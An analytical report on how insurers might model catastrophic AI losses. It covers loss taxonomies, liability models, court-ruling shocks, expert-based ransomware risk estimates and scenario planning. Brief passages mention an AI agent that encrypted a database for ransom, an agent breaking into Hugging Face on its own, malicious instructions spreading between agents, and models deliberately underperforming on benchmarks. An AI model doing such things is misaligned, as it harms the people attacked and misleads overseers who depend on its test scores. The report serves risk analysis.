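| Media, regulatory and protected information | Information | Building or running the AI infringes someone's rights | Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train Claude |
| Output generation failure | Intelligence | AI gives bad information and a person acts on it | Deloitte Australia partly refunded about A$440,000 for a government report with invented citations |
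| Automated decision failure | Intelligence | AI makes the bad decision itself | Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had made up |
| AI physical perils | Intelligence and tactics | AI causes injury or damage in the physical world | A Florida jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal crash with its driver assistance on and awarded $243 million |
| Adversarial exploitation | Tactics | People use AI to attack, or trick someone else's AI | In the JadePuffer attack, an AI agent encrypted a company's database and demanded bitcoin |
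| Supply chain and dependency failure | Technology stack | A model, or something it depends on, fails or disappears | The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market |

The three intelligence families differ in how much people trust the AI, whether to advise, to decide, or to act on the physical world. Laux and colleagues consider the first four families new to AI. They class the last two as AI's effect on cyber and crime, and put physical perils in both groups. A modeller could therefore cover a good part of their list with loadings.

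These families are too broad to serve as events in a catalogue. We can't give "hallucination" a yearly rate without specifying whose model hallucinates, about what, for how long and how many users it affects. A usable entry might be an error in a tax tool that 3,000 accountants rely on and that nobody notices for six weeks. Most of the incidents in the table affected only one company each, so they show what kinds of claim are possible but not how claims would accumulate.

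One event can also span several families. Suppose one hospital uses a flawed medical model to advise doctors (family two), another lets it schedule treatment automatically (family three), and a third connects it to a drug pump (family four). A modeller who gave each family its own rate would simulate three unrelated disasters. It would be better to define the event by its shared cause, the flawed medical model, and use the families to describe its consequences.

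### A grid with 66 empty squares

To show who might pay, Laux and colleagues draw a grid of the six families against eleven types of policy: cyber, crime, media, technology errors, professional indemnity, directors' liability, general liability, property, product liability, motor liability and standalone AI. Each insurer is supposed to mark every square as covered, as excluded, or as silent or unclear. CyberCube leaves them all blank because the answers depend on each insurer's policy wording. Hinton calls the grid the most useful page of the paper.

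Other insurers have been just as careful. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that names four AI loss scenarios, including a deepfake fraud and a provider outage. It notes that each involves different policies but doesn't list them.

A catastrophe modeller gets more from the grid by reading along a row. An insurer might find that one faulty output could lead to claims on its professional indemnity, directors' and media policies at the same time. The insurer may have set a separate limit for each type of policy without noticing that a single event could use up all of them.

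But the grid shows only whether an insurer might pay. The paper has no event rates, footprints, severity distributions or loss curve, so it doesn't quantify the risk, despite its subtitle, *A Framework for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk*. CyberCube's web summary, *Machine State of Mind*, calls the categories a starting point because insurers need to agree where losses come from before they can estimate their size. That is reasonable, but the case for AI as a separate peril still lacks the numbers that cyber models have.

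### How a liability catastrophe model works

Many of the losses in these families would come through lawsuits. The closest precedent for these is asbestos, which insurers covered for decades before the claims arrived, and which has cost them about $100 billion. Modelling firms have since built liability catastrophe models to find the next source of such claims. These models are less mature than hurricane models. *Casualty insurance is moving towards property-level analytical maturity* (Mixides, 2026) reports Moody's view that liability modelling is about where property modelling was in the mid-1990s.

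*Casualty Cat Modeling 101*, a Moody's presentation by Fuller and Lewis, lists five things a casualty catastrophe model has to do: identify emerging risks early, follow them through science and the courts, connect them to the activities of particular companies, estimate what those companies would lose, and work out how much of that loss falls on an insurer's policies. Companies take the place of the houses in a hurricane model, and the model uses what each company makes or does instead of its location.

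Moody's own system, CoMeta, searches published science for products and practices that may cause harm. Reville explains in *Casualty Named Peril* that the evidence at this stage is still too thin to support lawsuits. CoMeta then estimates how likely litigation is and how large it could be. According to Moody's *Casualty and financial lines insurance solutions*, the system monitors more than 300 such risks, links them to named companies through a database of over 580 million firms, and uses new American court filings to refine each event's footprint. Verisk's rival platform, Arium, takes account of litigation trends and the damages that plaintiffs might seek, according to Insurance Day.

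Grossman and Ramberg, in *Addictive software litigation*, follow one risk through the CoMeta process. The system flagged addictive software design in 2018, when few people accepted that an app's design could cause addiction. In 2022 David Loughran, a colleague at Moody's, used CoMeta to estimate that mass litigation would cost $15 billion on average across the economy, with a 5% chance of more than $70 billion. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for $375 million in civil penalties, and the next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and Google. By then, more than 4,000 cases targeted 166 companies, including makers of games, betting apps and chatbots.

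The smaller award probably matters more to insurers. Liability policies may not cover civil penalties, which often work like fines, but thousands of other plaintiffs could use the argument that won in Los Angeles. Insurers may not pay those claims either. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled that certain insurers had no duty to defend Meta, because the lawsuits alleged deliberate conduct rather than an accident. Meta said it would appeal. A model that accurately estimates the cost to society could therefore still be badly wrong about the cost to insurers.

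Loughran's estimate also assumed that plaintiffs would overcome the companies' legal defences. It gives a severity distribution but no frequency. If the yearly chance of such litigation had been 1%, it would have added $150 million to the average annual loss, and a loss above $70 billion would have had a return period of 2,000 years. At 10%, those figures would have been $1.5 billion and 200 years. Both probabilities are invented, but they show how much the results depend on the frequency, which is the hardest number to find.

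Moody's says that CoMeta also identified opioids and the weedkiller glyphosate before widespread litigation. That is encouraging, but a system that follows 300 risks ought to get some right. To judge its probabilities, an insurer would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by widespread litigation.

CoMeta's method suits some AI harms much better than others. Melly and Ramberg, in *Are today's casualty analytics good enough?*, already list AI chatbots among slow-developing liabilities, and psychologists can study whether chatbots harm teenagers. But a copyright claim will not appear in scientific journals first. In a study by Romanosky and Robinson of the research organisation RAND, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models (described in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI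 Losses*). By contrast, 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. A modeller who built an event list from incidents alone would therefore miss most of what people are suing over.

Timing also complicates liability losses, because many liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year even if the victim sues decades later. An insurer that stops covering a harmful AI product in 2027 would still owe claims on such policies sold in 2026. American courts have also let companies claim on several years of policies for one long-running cause, as with asbestos. An insurer that sold a company $10 million of cover in each of five years could then owe up to $50 million for a single cause.

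### When a court ruling is the event

Unlike a hurricane, which arrives on a particular day, a liability catastrophe can build for years without any obvious start. A court ruling can provide a clear starting point. Romanosky and Robinson use the term "legal shock" for a judgment or enforcement action that suddenly makes a common AI practice grounds for claims against many companies.

*Modeling Climate Change Litigation Risk* (Moody's, 2024) shows how to represent this in a model. The model starts with an event that could lead to litigation, such as a company breaking climate rules. "Coverage trigger pathways" then describe how the event could lead to a claim on each type of policy. The last part is a tree of legal outcomes, and each branch has a probability, a type of damages and a legal cost. Legal costs matter even when the plaintiffs lose. An Alaskan village sued ExxonMobil over climate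 damage and lost, and Moody's marks such cases as low for damages but high for legal costs.

Moody's also tracks "tipping point" cases, which could change how courts treat other lawsuits. Such a ruling would change the probabilities on many branches of the tree at once, because more people would sue and more of them would win.

Suppose an insurer covers 400 employers who all use AI in a similar way to screen job applicants. In a normal year, each employer has a 5% chance of being sued, and plaintiffs win 10% of the lawsuits. Each win costs the insurer $2 million. That gives each employer a 0.5% chance of a loss, or about two losses a year across the portfolio. Now suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a senior court rules this kind of screening illegal. After the ruling, half of the employers are sued and half of those lose, so the insurer has 100 losses totaling $200 million.

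| Version of the model | Average annual loss | 1-in-50-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| No ruling | $4 million | $10 million |
| No ruling, but separate lawsuits twice as common | $8 million | $18 million |
| Ruling included as an event | $8 million | about $200 million |

A loading that doubled the number of lawsuits would give the right average loss but put the 1-in-50-year loss at less than a tenth of its true size, because it would treat the lawsuits as unrelated. This error is the best argument for treating some AI risks as separate events, and the argument holds even if AI is not an unusual technology.

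The footprint of a ruling is the set of companies whose conduct fits the court's reasoning, so a few sentences in a judgment can change it greatly. In 2025 a court found that Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on a competitor's material. Ross closed after the lawsuit. But the judge noted that the case didn't involve generative AI, and an appeals court drew the same distinction in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). If either court had written more broadly, its ruling could have reached every company that trains a chatbot.

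### Five events under both approaches

Choosing between a loading and a separate peril is easier one event at a time. Loadings tend to omit some losses, and separate perils tend to count some losses twice.

| Event | With a loading | With a separate AI peril | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted ransomware | Works, since the cyber model has the victims and policies | Counts the attack again | Loading |
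| AI provider outage | Misses providers that are not in the catalogue | Can count a cloud failure again | New event in the cyber model |
| Mass wrongful advice | Adds separate mistakes but misses the shared one | Can count ordinary mistakes again | Separate event |
| Agent breaks into a third party | Can include the victim's losses but misses claims against the agent's owner | Can count the breach again | Separate event |
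| AI-designed pathogen | Works for known diseases but misses new ones | Can count outbreaks that the pandemic model already has | New event, shared by several models |

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that cyber insurers generally pay for ransomware and data breaches whether or not the criminals used AI. If an insurer's records show ten attacks a year and AI helped with four, adding an AI peril with a rate of four would count those four twice and bring the total to 14.

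AI providers run on cloud computing, so adding them to the cyber catalogue takes some care. If a cloud company's failure takes down a chatbot, an insurer that models the cloud and AI outages as unconnected events would count the same losses twice. The modeller has to decide whether each outage starts with the cloud company or the AI provider.

Professional liability insurers already expect a certain number of mistakes from accountants and doctors. If AI takes over some of the work, ordinary human mistakes should become less common, while the chance of one mistake reaching thousands of clients rises. A modeller who adds the losses from these widespread mistakes without subtracting those from the human mistakes avoided will overstate the average annual loss, although the tail may still be about right.

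The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why the fourth event is difficult. Laux and colleagues class it as an automated decision failure rather than an attack because the agent acted on its own, but Hugging Face could still treat it as an ordinary cyber attack. A cyber model can simulate the victim's costs, but the agent's owner might also face claims, perhaps from several victims. The model should produce both sets of losses from one event, and the modeller should remove that event from the ordinary breach rate.

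CyberCube's framework covers the pathogen in the least depth. It lists "Biological Agent/Design" as a single entry under physical perils, alongside product spoilage and faulty sensors. The grid has no column for life or health insurance, where a pandemic could cause enormous losses. The omission is understandable in a framework about property and liability insurance, but it excludes life and health losses from the deadliest peril listed.

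### When to use a loading

These cases suggest using a loading when AI changes a parameter of an event the model already contains, and adding a separate event when the cause is new or when one cause sets off several perils at once.

A quick test of whether an event belongs under a separate AI peril is to remove AI from its description. "Criminals use AI to send better phishing emails" becomes "criminals send better phishing emails", which a cyber model can handle. "An AI adviser gives 50,000 people the same wrong answer" becomes "an adviser gives 50,000 people the same wrong answer", but no existing liability model includes a human adviser with that many clients.

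Modellers can treat an AI outage as a separate event without building a separate model for it. The outage can be listed in the cyber catalogue, as long as it also triggers losses in other types of insurance. Each event must have one entry and one rate, and every affected model must use the same simulated event.

The rule also applies to perils outside cyber and pandemics. Some of the addictive software lawsuits already target chatbots, so an insurer that uses CoMeta may be counting part of its AI risk under another peril. It should check for that before adding a new event for harmful chatbots.

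### Arguments over what AI caused

One objection to treating AI as a separate peril is that people will disagree about which losses belong to it. If a tired doctor accepts a bad suggestion from a diagnostic tool, the cause might be the AI, the doctor or the hospital's staffing. The existing data are already inconsistent. Hinton reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in an Allianz survey, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Employees often use AI tools without permission or documentation, which makes AI's part in a loss hard to trace. Counts of lawsuits also vary. RAND's researchers used a database with 249 generative AI cases, while Gallagher Re cites more than 700 in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Some of that gap may come from how complete the databases are, but different definitions probably contribute too.

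Financial incentives will worsen disputes over whether AI caused a loss. Since January 2026, American insurers have had optional standard wording that excludes injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to use it. The insurer Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion that extends to executives' statements about AI. Under such wording, an insurer saves money if AI caused the loss, while the customer has a strong incentive to blame something else.

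The best reply is that a model's perils don't have to match the terms of insurance policies. Hurricane models can simulate wind and flooding from the same storm even though many home insurance policies cover only the wind. An AI catastrophe model can likewise simulate a flawed diagnostic tool and list the patients it harms, leaving the financial module to assign each policy a probability of paying. The Delaware ruling shows why the module should use a probability rather than a yes or no.

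Laux and colleagues argue that neither a standalone cyber policy nor a standalone AI policy could cover everything AI will affect, and they don't ask insurers to put all AI losses into one policy. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing products are expected to absorb a few large AI losses before AI becomes a class of its own.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that existing liability policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that worries about insuring it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Their argument weakens the case for a separate AI policy. But it supports modeling a separate AI event, because if these silent policies do pay, one flawed model could trigger many more of them than their insurers planned for.

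This reply doesn't help set the rates. A modeller who wants to know how often AI causes mass wrongful advice still has to decide which past cases count. Reville argues that insurers should name emerging liabilities in advance, as they do earthquakes and hurricanes, so that they can price them and limit how much they cover. Naming AI events would at least give claims staff something specific to record. But a useful history would take years to build up, and by then the AI systems that caused the early losses would be long out of date.

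## The case for building the hazard side from causal risk models

Because a claims history for AI would take years to build and would soon be out of date, some AI safety researchers propose estimating event rates without one. They break a possible disaster into the steps that lead to it, estimate each step, and multiply the estimates. A catastrophe modeller could put the resulting rate into an event catalogue or use it to justify a loading.

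The most developed version comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that published three papers with outside collaborators in December 2025. The papers cover the method, its application to cyber attacks, and how other industries model risk.

### A precedent in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has estimated the rates of rare accidents in this way for 50 years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to a 1975 study of reactor safety, the first to make systematic use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that was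 hard to predict with older methods but could be represented with these trees.

Nuclear engineers, though, can test a valve thousands of times and look up how often similar valves have failed. AI developers have no such failure rates, because they train their systems instead of assembling them from parts. Touzet and colleagues also describe the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not accept probabilities as grounds for certifying a submarine because nobody can verify them. An insurer can't do without probabilities, because it has to put a price on the risk.

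An insurer cannot use an AI company's other capability thresholds to work out how often people will get hurt, just as it cannot use the biological ones. Causal risk models are an attempt to estimate that frequency.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

Murray and colleagues divide their method into six steps, the first three of which leave AI out.

The modeller begins by choosing scenarios. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose nine for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, preferring realistic attacks that were already common and that AI was likely to affect. The nine range from an amateur's phishing emails to a state stealing missile designs.

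In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through unpatched internet-facing software, steal and encrypt data, and demand a ransom.

The second step is to split the scenario into four factors: the number of actors (here, criminal groups), the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and kept those the attack needed to succeed.

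The third step is to set baseline values for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. The researchers used police reports, company surveys and past cases, and an expert reviewed the figures.

| Factor | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
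| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Five further steps, such as finding the valuable data and copying it out, have chances of 80% to 90% each. Multiplying all nine chances gives 6.4%. The most likely values then give:

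10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

The figure of ten groups depends on a chain of assumptions. The researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Each assumption is reasonable, but small errors in several of them would change the result a lot.

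The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' reading of past cases. They inferred three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but the pathway gives 13. Either the baseline is nearly three times too low, or the criminals who appear in court cases and leaked records carry out more attacks than is typical.

A rough calculation that treats the factors as independent and doesn't yet include AI suggests that the top of a 90% range for yearly damage would be more than a hundred times the bottom.

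### From a test score to an attack rate

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurements of an AI system that can help set the factors. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and each applies only to the models tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new model.

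The cyber study uses two benchmarks, chosen from two dozen candidates. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

The fifth step links benchmark scores to factors. The researchers show an expert a benchmark task and ask what value a factor would take if criminals had an AI that could solve this task and all easier ones, but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives points on a curve. When a new AI model comes out, a modeller can run the benchmark and read the new value off the curve without going back to the expert.

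Suppose the experts conclude that a certain AI raises the chance of getting in from 60% to 80%, of running malicious code from 50% to 65%, and of spreading from 65% to 75%. The chance of a successful attack then doubles to 12.8%. If 13 groups now make 260 attempts each, expected damage rises 3.4 times, to about $352 million. These changes are invented, but they show the method's main advantage over choosing a loading of 3.4 directly, which is that someone who thinks 3.4 is too high can say which step they disagree with.

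The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller turns each expert's best guess and range for each factor into a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. In each repetition, all the values come from the same expert's distributions, so the simulation preserves any tendency of one expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once.

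The result shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly damage. An exceedance curve must also reflect how damage varies from year to year, so a modeller would have to simulate individual years within each draw to produce one.

### Nine experts and a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They took part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them individually. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for the ransomware scenario alone.

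The discussion was useful because many of the arguments had little to do with hacking skill. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the main obstacle is gaining a gang's trust. LockBit, once the largest of these gangs, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware and work alone. The experts also disagreed about whether groups would want to carry out more attacks, since this could attract police attention.

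Some of the estimates were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have reported wider ranges, but some did this much more consistently than others.

Repeating this process for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

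Both the human experts and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

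That is a serious problem for anyone using the other eight results. If the human experts were right about ransomware, the language model may have greatly underestimated AI's effect elsewhere too.

### Results for the nine scenarios

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. That case is probably the more relevant one by late 2026.

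In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. At least part of this reduction comes from how the language model's estimates represented uncertainty. Murray and colleagues found that the baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and that the model often replaced them with narrower, more even ones, which lowered the average. The explanation the model generated was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

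None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, but the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. This suggests that a modeller whose loadings adjust only the frequency of attacks will miss much of AI's effect. The study also found no sign that AI would help ransomware criminals move on to bigger victims, and mixed evidence of such a shift in attacks on power grids.

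The uncertainty grew with AI capability in almost every scenario. In the human estimates for ransomware, the average increase was higher than three quarters of the results because a minority of very high outcomes pulled it up. The language model differed most from the human experts in the tail, which is the part that matters most to a catastrophe modeller. The experts' tails became heavier as the hypothetical AI improved, while the language model's showed no clear pattern.

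Two assumptions raise the results. The researchers assumed that criminals have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and they left out any new defences. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions but consider the comparisons between scenarios and factors informative.

### Would better forecasters solve the problem?

Murray and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models made reasonable but not fully accurate forecasts. They expect this skill to improve as the models' general abilities improve.

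That is a good reason to repeat the study with newer models. AI estimators only need to match human estimators to be useful, since they are much faster and cheaper. A modeller could rerun hundreds of estimates whenever a new AI system came out.

But skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of attack rates. Researchers can check an ordinary forecast against the outcome, but nobody will ever learn how many ransomware groups would have existed if AI could solve one particular puzzle and nothing harder. The cyber study's five simulated experts were also the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared many mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed.

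### Do benchmark scores predict successful attacks?

The whole method depends on a link between test scores and real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data establish this link, so the curves consist entirely of opinion.

The way they handled BountyBench shows how loose the connection can be. The benchmark has no built-in order of difficulty, so they ranked its 47 tasks with the help of a language model. The best AI system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, with up to three tries at each. They added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and so treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, and its other three successes were on tasks the method assumed it couldn't do.

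The phishing result raises a different doubt, because phishing showed the largest increase even though neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The language model based its estimate on AI's known ability to write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The estimate may well be correct, but it had little to do with the hacking tasks in the benchmarks.

Even a perfect measure of hacking skill would leave out much of what determines the damage. In the baseline, only about 30% of victims pay the ransom, and whether they pay depends mostly on their backups, finances and company policy.

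Agreement between estimators doesn't prove that their estimates are right, because they could all be wrong in the same direction. A reviewer's approval doesn't prove it either. Murray and colleagues changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending all twelve to an expert, who objected to all three altered figures. This is good evidence that the expert read the figures carefully, but it doesn't prove that the other nine were right.

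A controlled trial, like the one with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, would be a much better test. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before similar trials in cybersecurity, so that others can check the predictions against the results.

They have also made one prediction that real attacks could test. They expect that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data, enough for security firms to notice. If this doesn't happen, something in the model is wrong, but the cause of any rise would still be uncertain, because criminals' methods and defences change along with AI.

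For now, benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that a rate should go up, but poor evidence of by how much. A modeller can use them to decide which scenarios to examine first, but it would be a mistake to treat a ten-point rise in a score as a measured rise in claims.

### Where the list of events would come from

The cyber study examines a few scenarios in depth, but a catastrophe model also needs a long list of events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to compile that list.

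Causal risk models start from an AI system's "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, an AI agent might be able to find software flaws, know how hospital systems work and have permission to run code. The assessor works forwards from these aspects to possible harms, much as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm, such as 500 hospitals losing their patient records, to everything that could cause it.

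Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm caused by an AI's competence from harm caused by its incompetence. The hospital agent might help a criminal because it is good at hacking, or it might misread an instruction and delete the records. The second case has no attacker, so a list of criminal scenarios would miss it.

They also cover what could spread or amplify the harm, including small effects that accumulate, failures that occur together and attackers who exploit a weakness. A modeller could use these factors to decide whether an incident belongs in the catalogue. If a faulty agent deletes one hospital's records, the loss is an ordinary claim, but it would be a catastrophe if the same agent did this in 500 hospitals.

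To estimate likelihood, they multiply three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

They then place the result in a broad band rather than give an exact figure. This is sensible for events with no history, but it leaves the modeller with a lot to do. The modeller has to express the probability per year before adding the event to a catalogue. And if the band runs from 0.01% to 0.1% a year, a $10 billion event could have a return period anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 years.

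Murray and colleagues warn that the approach could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That is less of a drawback for a catastrophe model, which can hold tens of thousands of events. A modeller could use Wisakanto and colleagues' method to list the events, then reserve the expensive expert estimates for those that contribute most to the tail.

### From separate attacks to a catastrophe

The ransomware pathway produces about 128 successful attacks a year, each on one company. If the attacks are unrelated, the total hardly varies from year to year. Even a 1-in-100 year would bring only about 155 attacks and $126 million of damage, assuming the baseline values are correct.

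Suppose that a tenth of the attacks come from rare campaigns in which criminals use AI to exploit one flaw at 640 companies within hours. If such a campaign occurs once every 50 years on average, expected damage is still $104 million a year, but the 1-in-100 year now costs about $615 million. The original pathway gives the same result in both cases because it has no footprint.

The scenario about criminals who steal passwords and sell them comes close to this problem. One phishing campaign can reach thousands of targets, but the scenario models each target separately, so it sets the chance of preparing a campaign successfully to 100%. That works for estimating an average. An insurer would instead need to make the campaign the event, with all its victims in the footprint.

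Nuclear modellers already separate these stages. They estimate how often a reactor core suffers damage, then the chance that radiation escapes, then the harm to people and the environment outside. A catastrophe model for AI needs something like the third stage, but mapping who uses the affected software instead of where the radiation goes. The closest scenario is an attack on a large American power company, in which a state attacker switches off some 30 substations at once and cuts power to about a million customers.

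Dependence between scenarios is easier to add because all nine use the same two benchmarks. The fix for linked cyber and pandemic models also works here. The model draws one set of benchmark scores for each simulated year and uses it to set the factors in every scenario.

Other connections would take more work. A higher chance of success should attract more criminals, but the researchers estimated the two separately. Passwords stolen in one scenario can lead to ransomware attacks in another, so adding the scenarios together could count some damage twice. If test scores understate what AI systems can do, perhaps because a model deliberately underperforms, the estimates for all nine scenarios will be too low at once.

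The hardest thing to add is what the scenarios leave out. The ransomware scenario covers about ten of an estimated 700 affiliates. Multiplying its damage by 70 would assume that the rest behave the same way, and the researchers chose a narrow scenario to avoid that assumption. Because they favor common attacks, they are also more likely to miss new ones.

Events without an attacker need different factors. For an AI tax adviser, the modeller might replace the number of attempts with the number of software updates. If there are 12 updates a year, each with a 2% chance of introducing a serious error and a 10% chance that testing misses it, the rate is 12 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.024 a year, or about one event every 42 years. These numbers are also invented, but a company that keeps records of its updates and tests could replace them with real ones.

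Risk modellers typically allow for causes they haven't thought of by adding a leak term, which gives an event some chance of happening by a route that is not in the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. An insurer should set it above zero, although it would have to choose the number by judgement alone.

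## The case for scenarios before probabilities

Loadings, separate perils and causal models all need a yearly rate that is hard to justify. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues ask the industry to begin with the size of the loss. They want formal catastrophe scenarios, which insurers could use long before anyone has a full probabilistic model. These scenarios are what modellers call deterministic, meaning that each one describes a single event in detail and follows it through to a loss, without estimating how often it would happen.

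### Claims data that is out of date on arrival

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover, collecting claims data and raising the limits as their actuarial models improve. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, an insurer that based its 2027 prices on 2025 claims would rely on evidence from agents that could only complete tasks 1/64 as long. As tasks get longer, customers trust agents with different work, so different mistakes lead to claims, although losses don't automatically grow.

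The Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, advises insurers to start by selling small pilot policies now and to learn from them, as they did with cyber insurance, because perfect data may never come (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). Insurers can run these pilots and use scenarios too. They can learn from the pilots how AI claims arise, even if the prices soon go out of date, and use a scenario to work out how many policies they can sell before a single event could ruin them.

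### What a scenario should contain

Trout and colleagues want each scenario to contain much more than a story, but some of the items they list require a yearly rate, which a scenario doesn't have.

| Item | Meaning | Possible without a yearly rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | What fails, and which losses count as part of the event | Yes |
| Transmission channels | How the failure reaches many policies | Yes |
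| Probable maximum loss | The largest loss the insurer considers realistic | Yes, unless the insurer defines it by a return period |
| 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses | Points on the exceedance curve | No |
| Attachment points | The size of loss at which reinsurance starts to pay | Yes, to test existing ones |
| Aggregate stop-loss | Reinsurance that pays once a year's total losses pass a set amount | Partly, since the year's other losses matter |
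| Retrocession needs | Reinsurance that reinsurers buy for themselves | Yes |
| Capital consumption | How much of the insurer's capital the event uses up | Yes |

They ask modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's, and academic groups such as the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, to do this work. They also want public bodies to commission scenarios or push insurers to write them. In Britain, these bodies are the Bank of England, its insurance supervisor (the Prudential Regulation Authority) and the Council of Lloyd's. In the United States, the Federal Insurance Office already prompts insurers each year to model a terrorist attack, and it could choose one that involves AI. Public bodies have a role because every insurer would benefit from good scenarios but none would gain enough to pay for them alone.

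Trout and colleagues suggest many scenarios besides court rulings and the failure of a model provider. One is a flaw like the one researchers found in Salesforce's Agentforce, which affected every AI agent built on the platform and could have leaked customer data. In another, malicious instructions could spread from one agent to another. Agents from different companies could also trigger each other, as trading algorithms have done in flash crashes. This last scenario would be the hardest to write, since Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study such events full time.

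They also give reasons to expect smaller losses, which a scenario writer should include. Most application developers have a backup AI provider, and companies replace so much of their AI software every few months that hidden flaws have less time to build up.

### What official bodies had done by December 2026

Trout and colleagues say their request echoes one from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. In January 2026, the committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The comparison overstates how much the two requests overlap. The committee was worried about market shocks that automated systems might trigger, and such a crash could destroy a lot of wealth without producing many insurance claims.

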